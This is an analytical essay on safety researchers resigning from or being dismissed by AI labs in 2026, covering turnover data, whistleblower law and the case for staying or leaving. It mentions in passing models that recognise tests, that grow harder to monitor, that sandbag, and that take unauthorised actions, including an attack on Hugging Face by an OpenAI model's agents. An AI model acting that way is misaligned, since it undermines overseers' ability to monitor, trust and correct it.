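Coxon finally quit because of this pressure, combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor. He said that models knowing they were being tested, an idea researchers had once treated as science fiction, was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also contributed to his decision.

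Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed for six. This makes it hard to believe that his warning was marketing for the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too, so he had no obvious financial motive there either. Giving up the money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his predictions more accurate, and four months is a short time in which to judge how a company behaves under pressure.

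Neither company answered reporters immediately, and The Next Web later reported that Anthropic had issued no corporate response. Two of Coxon's former colleagues did respond.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X about 83 minutes after Coxon's post, judging by the two posts' ID numbers. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

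Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted about five hours later. He agreed with Coxon about what AI developers believe, and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He believed researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's account of what people at the labs believe, but they did not endorse everything he had written. Coxon had accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, whereas Hubinger wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best," and he kept working there. Marks blamed competition, as Coxon had, but did not conclude that he should leave.

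Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had similar beliefs about the danger but made different choices. Coxon and Hubinger disagreed about whether a careful person does more good inside a company in the AI race or outside it. Departures are therefore a poor measure of how worried staff are. Someone who counted only resignations would have assumed Hubinger and Marks were content until the evening they posted.

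Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The survey set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is more pessimistic than the similar number suggests. Other serious researchers put the risk far lower, some near zero. Hubinger and Marks also both chose to work on AI safety, and people who choose that work probably worry more than their colleagues do. Marks's claim that senior employees are the most concerned would be important if it held across whole companies, but he gave no figures.

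### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety and alignment staff:

- Tomek Korbak studied how well overseers can monitor models through their chains of thought, and had helped look for the cause of the drop in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra and related models. He was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.
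- Mikita Balesni worked on alignment tests and monitorability, and had also taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. Before that he was a founding member of Apollo Research.
- Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. She had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown, which the July petition took up.

In its first statement, OpenAI accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. On October 8 the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted their own account on X.

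Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He was told verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

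Balesni had heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. According to the letter, board members and top executives knew he was working on an agreement among companies to preserve monitorability. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

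OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she had asked the IT department to remove it, but they hadn't. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied being the source for a September 1 article in *The Information* about a new technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

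OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals followed a thorough investigation and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

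The dispute is mostly about what the rules allowed, and less about the basic events than the two sides' statements suggest. Korbak and Balesni accept that they talked a great deal with outsiders, and Wang accepts that she opened an email not meant for her. NPR paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the misconduct "went beyond" the work with an evaluator, which implies that this work was part of the case. That fits what Korbak says he was told.

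OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter describes an unprecedented investigation for which the company was still developing policies "in real time." If that is right, it would be harsh to dismiss someone for misjudging where the limits were. But an employee who acts in good faith under unsettled rules may still have shared something without permission. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were serious. An employer may have good reasons to keep such details private, such as protecting the information that was mishandled, but it is then asking the public to trust it in a dispute about its own conduct.

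The main reason to suspect OpenAI of punishing people for safety work is that two of the three it fired had helped with an investigation that embarrassed the company. Balesni wrote that he thought the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. But people who handle such investigations also handle unusually sensitive information and talk to outsiders more than their colleagues do, so they would be more likely than most to lose their jobs over confidentiality even if the company had no wish to punish them.

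Whichever side is right, the dismissals may have frightened others. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that if conduct that was normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is." Wang went further and warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next." All of them had already left, and they named no current employee who felt this way. The fear is plausible, though, because a researcher who wants to send METR a puzzling log but doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong has a good reason not to send it.

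OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing anything about the three cases. The letter asked it to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. It also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and to stop any development that would make its models even harder to monitor. Although two of the three had worked on monitorability, they did not criticise OpenAI for releasing Astra.

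### Dismissals, resignations and the other labs

Dismissals should be counted separately because the employer chose them. They may show how a company treats critics, but not that anyone wanted to leave. All four of the year's known dismissals were at OpenAI. The table leaves out Tworek, who did not work on safety or contribute to a public warning about it.

| Month | Person | Company | How they left | Main reason given |
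|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Beiermeister | OpenAI | Dismissed | OpenAI alleges discrimination; she denies it |
| January | Vallone | OpenAI | Moved to Anthropic | Not stated |
| February | Sharma | Anthropic | Resigned | Pressure to set values aside |
| February | Hitzig | OpenAI | Resigned | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| July | Achiam | OpenAI | Resigned | Not stated |
| July | Heidecke | OpenAI | Left during the reorganisation | Not stated |
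| July | Agarwal | OpenAI | Left | Not stated |
| August | Bakalar | OpenAI | Left | Not stated |
| September | Coxon (model training) | Anthropic | Resigned | The race to superintelligence |
| October | Korbak, Wang, Balesni | OpenAI | Dismissed | OpenAI alleges mishandled information; they deny wrongdoing |

David Robinson also resigned from OpenAI around the time of the October dismissals, but Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between his resignation and the dismissals. Including him, nine people left without being dismissed, seven of them from OpenAI. "Not stated" means that the press reports give no reason from the person, who may still have had one.

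The other frontier labs are harder to compare. Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced within about a day of each other in February that they were leaving. Neither cited a dispute over safety. Musk said xAI had reorganised to work faster and had parted with some people as a result. Axios reported in its article on Coxon that researchers had resigned over safety, "particularly from Google," after years of work there, but it gave no names or dates.

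If few safety staff resigned publicly from xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, that would not show that they were happier than staff elsewhere. A company with few safety staff can have only a few such resignations. Reporters also follow OpenAI and Anthropic especially closely, and a resignation makes a better story when the lab has made safety part of its identity, as Anthropic has.

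## Do early releases cause safety staff to leave?

None of the safety staff who left and explained why cited a particular model's early release as their main reason. Early releases may still have caused some of them to leave, because a person can lose patience over several launches and then describe the problem as one of priorities or trust. The full claim is that an early release provokes a dispute, the dispute leads safety staff to leave, and their absence weakens the checks on the next release, making it easier to rush.

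### From release to dispute

Good evidence would be objections to a specific launch that safety staff raised at the time and that documents or people on both sides confirm. Two cases come close. Google's reviewers listed serious risks before the company launched Bard, and even the executive accused of overruling them accepts that they did. At OpenAI, the preparedness team member who defended the GPT-4o tests still called the schedule "squeezed."

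Some disputes are about what a lab should sell, and more testing would not settle them. One example is Ryan Beiermeister's opposition to sexual content in ChatGPT. CNN (2026) cited Beiermeister's later dismissal from OpenAI as a sign of tension between researchers worried about safety and executives eager for revenue.

For most of the 2025 models with late or missing reports, the known objections came from outsiders, such as former employees and researchers at rival labs. Early releases sometimes provoke disputes, but current staff may have objected in private, so nobody outside the labs can tell how often.

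### From dispute to departure

A departing employee's statement naming the release would be good evidence that it made them leave, but a comparison of departure rates would be better. Suppose eight of 20 people who worked on a rushed set of tests left within a year, while only three of 20 similar colleagues on other projects did. That would suggest the rushed tests caused some of the departures, even if nobody gave a reason. No lab has published such a comparison.

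Zoë Hitzig comes closest to citing a release as her reason for leaving. She resigned from OpenAI the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, so a single product decision can push someone out quickly, but she was objecting to a business model, not to an early release.

The timing of a resignation is, on its own, weak evidence that a launch caused it. Jan Leike resigned within days of GPT-4o's launch, but if a lab makes 12 notable launches a year at random times, about 21% of departures will fall in the week after one by chance. People may also take a long time to leave, and a search for resignations soon after a launch would miss those who do. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had started to consider leaving OpenAI before the board crisis of November 2023 and regretted not leaving then. He quit in April 2024.

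### From departure to weaker checks

There is no clear public case of a lab dropping, shortening or badly running a test because the people who used to run it had left. Such a case would be needed to show that departures weaken later checks. In April 2025, after many safety staff had left, OpenAI allegedly dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had been given extra training in risky fields. The timing fits, but nobody has shown that a lack of staff was the reason.

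The summer of 2026 offered a better test. OpenAI lost its head of safety systems and two other senior people in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If departures quickly weakened the checks, the next flagship model should have been easier to release. Instead, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

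This is evidence against a large immediate effect, though OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. The tests might also have been better if the people who left had stayed.

Some effects would take longer to appear. Goldman points out that researchers working on future AGI developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models. If such researchers leave, the next launch may go ahead as planned, but a safeguard they would have invented later may never be developed. Research can continue after a team is dissolved, though. Some members of OpenAI's Superalignment team moved to other teams and continued similar work.

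Findings from other industries would be hard to apply to AI labs. If a hospital ward loses half its nurses, fewer people care for the same number of patients, and the hospital can count falls and infections before and after. A lab can automate some of a departed tester's work, and it has no count of the faults the tester would have found. Labs also release too few models to compare accident rates.

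### Other reasons to leave

Many safety staff could have earned more elsewhere. According to Fortune (2024), experienced AI researchers were reportedly getting pay packages as high as $10 million when Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024 to do basically the same job. Fortune took his move as a sign that a commitment to safety helps a company recruit. Someone who is unhappy with a launch is more likely to resign if a rival will pay them to continue their research.

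People also move for reasons that have little to do with safety. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former head of safety, left in 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines with Mira Murati. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that she left the start-up because of the toll on her health and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI. She probably wouldn't have gone back for that job if she had left OpenAI in protest at how it handled safety.

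Employees often wait to leave until they own their shares or can sell them, so a resignation just after a launch may have been timed to the shares rather than prompted by the launch. Amodei reportedly worries that AI workers are putting money before the mission, and Anthropic has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero (Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and more of its staff may leave once they can sell, whatever it releases.

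In a reorganisation or a dismissal, the company chooses the date. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the July 2026 change as the latest in a long line of safety exits and disbanded teams. Exits and disbanded teams often come together, but a company may dissolve a team for reasons unrelated to a launch and leave its members without the jobs they wanted. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October over an alleged "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) did not choose to leave.

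The effect of lost trust in leaders is harder to separate from the effect of releases. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were untrustworthy and not serious enough about safety. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Distrust is a separate explanation only if people would have lost trust without the early releases. If a director stops believing the chief executive because of what he said about a release's safety review, the release is part of the cause.

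Competition could also cause both the early releases and the departures. A lab racing its rivals may hurry its launches and, separately, give its computing power to products instead of long-term safety research. Safety staff would then leave over the lack of computing power in the same months as rushed launches, even if they had no objection to the launches. Giving these staff more computing power might keep them, but delaying a launch would not.

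Competition can push researchers out without any dispute over safety, as it did at Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) spoke to five current and former employees for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. They blamed recruitment by rivals, frustration at Google's place in the race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. DeepMind had also reorganised around its Gemini models, and researchers who had joined to do open-ended science ended up building products. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" was similar.

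### The bias in public resignations

People who leave on principle are more likely to explain themselves publicly than people who leave for a better salary. Suppose that 100 people leave a lab, 20 of them over safety. Ten of those 20 publish their reasons, but only four of the other 80 do. Readers would see 14 explanations, ten of them about safety, and might conclude that safety caused 71% of the departures when it caused 20%.

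Reporters can add to this bias by looking for a common theme. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (February 2026) described at least four "loud quitting" exits at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week. It said the reasons varied but concluded that key safety people were leaving over ethical concerns. The xAI co-founders who left that week had not cited any dispute over safety.

Public statements can also understate criticism, because confidentiality agreements and valuable shares keep some people quiet. Fortune (2026) observed that most public criticism from departing researchers had been aimed at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely avoided it. Anthropic's staff may have had less to complain about, but fewer of them had left relative to the company's size, and they had a lot of money at stake. Public statements can therefore show that some people left for a particular reason, but not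 how common that reason is.

### Was the loss at OpenAI larger than normal turnover?

Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16 during 2024. To judge whether that drop is unusual, we need to know how many would normally have left.

The most useful published figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks employment through online profiles. It found that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier stayed to the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Fortune (2025) described these as retention figures for employees "hired over the last two years," which would include people who had joined a month before. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* is closer to SignalFire's definition, and says the Anthropic group joined between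 2021 and early 2023.

The data have serious limits. They come from LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and may not update, and they cover whole companies rather than just safety staff. They also cover only each employee's first two years, and longer-serving employees may leave at a different rate.

If people leave at a steady rate, 67% retention over 24 months means that about 87.5% (0.67^(8/24)) remain after eight months. A team of 30 would lose an average of 3.75 people in eight months and 9.9 in two years. Kokotajlo's estimate implies a loss of 14. The table shows how unusual a loss that large would be over different periods if each person decided independently whether to leave.

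| Period | Expected loss from a team of 30 | Chance of losing 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.8 | About 5 in 1 million |
| 12 months | 5.4 | About 3 in 10,000 |
| 18 months | 7.8 | About 1 in 90 |
| 24 months | 9.9 | About 1 in 12 |

Kokotajlo described an exodus during 2024 but gave no exact date for the starting count of 30. That loss is extraordinary over eight months but only somewhat high over two years, so it would be much less remarkable if the count was from early 2023.

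The real chances are also higher than those in the table, because colleagues influence one another and OpenAI dissolved the main team in May. Still, the conclusion does not depend on counting all 14 departures. Goldman names ten people who left, and at the normal rate a team of 30 would lose that many in eight months only about once in 400 times.

DeepMind's AlphaFold team, which built a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how departures add up over a longer period. Its 2021 paper named 29 authors, and 13 of them (45%) had left by August 2026, almost the same share as in Kokotajlo's estimate. Nolan calls these losses heavy, but at DeepMind's 78% retention rate, a team of 29 would be expected to lose about 13 people in five years.

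*OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (Sherwood News, 2024) reports that only 41 (about 6%) of the 702 employees who had signed a November 2023 letter supporting Altman had left by September 2024. The count, by the company Live Data Technologies, covers almost the same months as Kokotajlo's estimate.

That figure probably understates turnover across the company, because people who supported Altman had more reason to stay, many of the researchers who left had not signed the letter, and some profiles would have been out of date. But OpenAI had only about 770 employees at the time of the letter. Even if all 68 employees who had not signed it had left, the total loss would have been 109 people, or 14%. If the profiles had also missed half of the signers who left, the loss would have been about 19%, still far below 47%.

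OpenAI's AGI safety staff therefore seem to have left at a much higher rate than their colleagues in 2024, unless Kokotajlo's numbers were badly wrong or covered a much longer period. This makes ordinary turnover a poor explanation, but early releases are only one possible cause. The same people had also been through the board crisis, a shortage of computing power and the disbanding of their main team.

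SignalFire (2026) is more recent but gives no retention rates for AI labs. It reports turnover of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies. If that is a yearly rate, a team of 30 would lose fewer than two people in eight months.

Other measures combine departures with hiring. Nolan reports a Zeki Data analysis of 20,900 technical staff at ten companies, which found that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* reports that both companies grow their engineering teams only two to three times faster than they lose people. A lab that hires quickly can have a high ratio even if it loses many staff. Zeki estimates that OpenAI's technical staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. At 5.7 hires per departure, that would mean about 21 departures a year for every 100 people employed at the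 start of the year.

*Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the typical Anthropic employee has been there for nine months. This is even weaker evidence about departures, because a company that doubled its staff in nine months would have the same figure if nobody had left.

### Records that could answer the question

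A proper study would need monthly records from several labs, going back to at least 2022. For each employee, the records should include:

- team, role, and starting and leaving dates
- whether the person resigned, was dismissed or lost their role in a reorganisation
- which launches they tested or reviewed, and any objections they recorded
- dates when they could collect or sell shares
- the reason they gave for leaving, and where they went next

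Researchers would also need the date of every release and how much time and computing power the lab used to test it. They should decide which releases were premature before they see who left. Otherwise, they may call a release premature because people resigned after it.

Research staff who do not work on safety would be the comparison group. Job offers, share sales and low morale affect them too, so a rise in departures among safety staff alone would be more informative than a rise across the lab. The comparison would not remove the effect of competition, which may hurt safety teams more than others. For that, researchers would also have to compare careful and premature releases that the same lab made under similar pressure. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

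| If this is the main cause | The records should show |
|---|---|
| Early releases | More exits among safety staff after premature releases than after careful ones, especially among those who tested the model |
| Job offers | Exits by safety and other research staff when rivals recruit |
| Equity | Exits soon after people can collect or sell shares |
| Reorganisations | Exits mostly from the teams that changed |
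| Lost trust in leaders | Exits after leadership disputes, even when releases are careful |
| Competition | More exits when a lab cuts resources for safety research, whether or not it delays its launches |

One lab would not provide enough data to show whether early releases cause safety staff to leave. At OpenAI's normal rate, a team of 30 loses about 1.5 people in three months, so a rise to three after a premature release could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, researchers would need about 16 premature releases and 16 careful ones, each with a safety team of that size. No single lab is known to have made that many, so they would have to combine data from several. They would also have to follow people for more than three months to count those who, like Kokotajlo, take longer to leave.

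The labs already have most of these records in their payroll and personnel systems, and could give them to an independent researcher who published only totals. The reasons people give for leaving would be the least reliable data, because an employee with unsold shares has little to gain from being frank in an exit interview. An outside interviewer could ask former employees again in confidence a year later, when more of them would be free to answer.

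## Can safety staff change a release decision by staying or by leaving?

Safety staff rarely have the power to stop a launch. At OpenAI and Anthropic, one or two executives make the final decision, so an employee who thinks a model is not ready has to persuade them or pressure them from outside. Some employees have objected internally, signed open letters, complained to regulators or resigned. Companies have sometimes changed course afterwards, but the change is usually hard to trace to any one of these acts.

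### Objecting inside the company

The best evidence for staying is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company acted on bad results in its own tests, and nobody had to resign or go to the press. However, there is no public account of safety staff talking executives out of a launch they wanted. At Google in 2023, reviewers reportedly opposed the launch of Bard, but the company went ahead with extra guardrails and a disclaimer.

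An objection probably has a better chance of changing a release decision when it comes with a measurement the company already cares about. OpenAI could compare GPT-6.1 with the model it was already selling. In April 2025, some testers felt that a GPT-4o update was slightly off, but they had no such measurement, and OpenAI launched the update.

Even very senior staff may be unable to slow a company down much. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." OpenAI had paused some training that summer but restarted its main run before the essay appeared.

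Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some of the employees who worried in November about releasing their companies' strongest models also thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both companies replied by describing their precautions, but neither said that staff objections had led to them. The employees had also gone beyond objecting internally by talking to a reporter.

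### The 2024 letter on the right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at either company.

The signers argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems but have little obligation to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could disclose these dangers, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. For example, a company that tested a model for one week instead of four might not have broken any law.

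They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make no agreements that ban criticism over risks, and do not punish critics by interfering with equity they have already earned.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns with these bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
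4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could decide on their own that the other routes had failed. The signers partly dealt with this by agreeing that staff should use the anonymous route first, once a good one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go public.

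Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signers for calling the company reckless while offering few details. Readers can fairly complain about this, but people asking for release from confidentiality agreements cannot easily supply confidential details. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) connected the letter to the industry's habit of releasing products widely before resolving concerns about their safety. The signers did not name any release that should have waited.

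Twelve days before the letter appeared, OpenAI had promised not to enforce most of its non-disparagement agreements, so the letter did not cause that change. California later wrote some similar protections into law, but it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

### The 2026 letter on pacing AI development

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had about 100 times as many signers. An early version had 1,171 names, and the total later passed 1,300. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki, Jan Leike and Mark Chen, the OpenAI executive who had just merged the company's safety and research organisations. The letter came out on July 28, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

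The signers warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to back work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the whole field. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. One signer, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, also wanted labs to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

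Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's involvement helps explain why so many people could sign by name. It also makes the letter poor evidence of what employees thought about their own companies' launches, because they could sign it without criticising anything their employer had done.

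OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to the growing concern, but the companies were also investigating models that had taken unauthorised actions during tests. In late September, several labs went to the White House and signed an accord that included audits, which could become one of the tools the signers wanted. The accord did not limit the speed of development.

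### Reporting to the authorities

Employees can also complain to a regulator. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. They said the company's agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal authorities and required them to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. There is no public record of a penalty against OpenAI.

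The whistleblowers could complain about the contracts because securities law forbids companies from obstructing reports to the regulator. A complaint that OpenAI had tested a model too quickly would have had much less legal basis.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, strengthens the position of some safety staff. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists, but not proof.

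SB 53 also protects staff who report violations of the law itself. This protection may be more useful, because the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, an employee can report the omission without having to show that the model is dangerous.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and inform directors at least quarterly. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

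The law still leaves large gaps:

- **Who can report.** It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who trained models, would probably not have qualified, and contractors do not. Other California law protects employees more generally, but mainly when they report something illegal.
- **Who can receive the report.** Staff can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. The law doesn't protect them if they go to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR.
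- **What they can report.** Most disputes over releases fall below the threshold for a catastrophe. A GPT-4o update that flattered users would be hard to fit into the law, as would advertising in ChatGPT.

SB 53 gives the 2024 signers only part of what they asked for. It protects reports to the authorities but not public warnings, even those made as a last resort.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly adds duties for companies. According to the trade publication The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These duties also help employees, because New York's general whistleblower law protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of law to a public body. Once the act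 is in force, an employee who knows that a company has hidden a serious incident will be able to report a clear violation.

The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further in some ways. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects contractors and, in narrow circumstances, people who go to the press.

### Resigning in public

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that one person's departure can draw a lot of attention. Within hours, two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him about the danger. Four days later, Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman supported him. But Amodei gave other reasons, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and may have been working on the essay long before Coxon posted. There is no evidence that any lab delayed or withdrew a model because Coxon left.

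Coxon's resignation led another former employee, Joe Benton, to speak up sooner than he had planned about why he left Anthropic's safety team. This effect is easier to establish because Benton described it himself in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), about two weeks after leaving.

Going public can also make someone a target. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of online attacks on former employees and others who warned about AI. Some attackers called the warnings a paid influence campaign. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own interests promoted the attacks, though he also thinks the well-funded groups that warn about AI deserve scrutiny.

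The strongest pressure that lab employees have applied was a threat to leave together. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within a week. A company can replace one researcher fairly easily, but not most of its workforce. However, the staff helped reverse a decision by directors who had complained that Altman resisted oversight, and no group of that size is known to have threatened to leave over the release of a model.

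### Bengio's case for leaving

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded employees to quit. His essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. Executives say that investors, China and less careful rivals leave them little choice, but Bengio does not accept this. He also does not expect governments to regulate the companies in time.

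Bengio thinks people can do useful safety work elsewhere. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore recruiting as well as advising, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

His most personal argument is about self-deception. For years he played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Lab employees face a similar temptation, strengthened by their valuable shares. An employee who concludes that they can do the most good by staying in a well-paid, interesting job may be right, but should check their reasoning more carefully than they would for an inconvenient conclusion.

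In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) argues that the same problem affects the wider field of AI safety, where junior researchers hold back criticism because they want mentors and jobs at the labs. Coefficient Giving, which Douglas describes as by far the largest funder, has never directly paid for campaigns for a pause, and its chief executive left to join Anthropic. Douglas thinks the field needs both cooperation with the labs and outside pressure on them, and has put too much into cooperation.

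### The case for staying

Bengio concedes that insiders have access to far more information and resources than the public. This is the best reason to stay. Only people with access can test an unreleased model, and labs give outsiders very little time, as Apollo Research found with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own staff discovered how hard it was to catch Astra underperforming on purpose.

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, adds that a lab can easily find someone equally talented who cares less about catastrophic risks. Leaving would then make the lab less careful without slowing it down. An insider can also resign later, and resigning will attract more attention than refusing a job, especially if several colleagues leave together.

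The replacement argument has some merit, but it also reduces the value of staying. Suppose an experienced tester has a 10% chance each year of finding a fault that delays a dangerous launch, and a less careful replacement would have a 7% chance. Over three years, their chances of finding at least one such fault are about 27% and 20%, so staying adds about 7.5 percentage points. Resigning publicly would do more good if it had more than a 7.5% chance of preventing something equally harmful. Few resignations get nearly as much attention as Coxon's, so for most people that chance is probably low. It would be higher for someone who had seen serious misconduct and could legally describe it, or who could leave as part of a large group.

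Halberstadt also recommends setting public "red lines" before taking a job. A tester might promise to resign if the company launches a model before finishing its tests for dangerous abilities. This partly answers Bengio's worry about self-deception, because the employee decides what would be unacceptable before having shares and friends at the company. The red line works only if it is specific enough that the employee can't explain away a breach.

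Another reply concerns what happens if the race continues. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the term SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the view that careful companies should stop even if their rivals do not, and that worried employees should quit. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's case against this view. Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that it will happen. Without one, he thinks the best hope is for the most safety-minded companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. That plan is less likely to work if the employees who worry most leave those companies.

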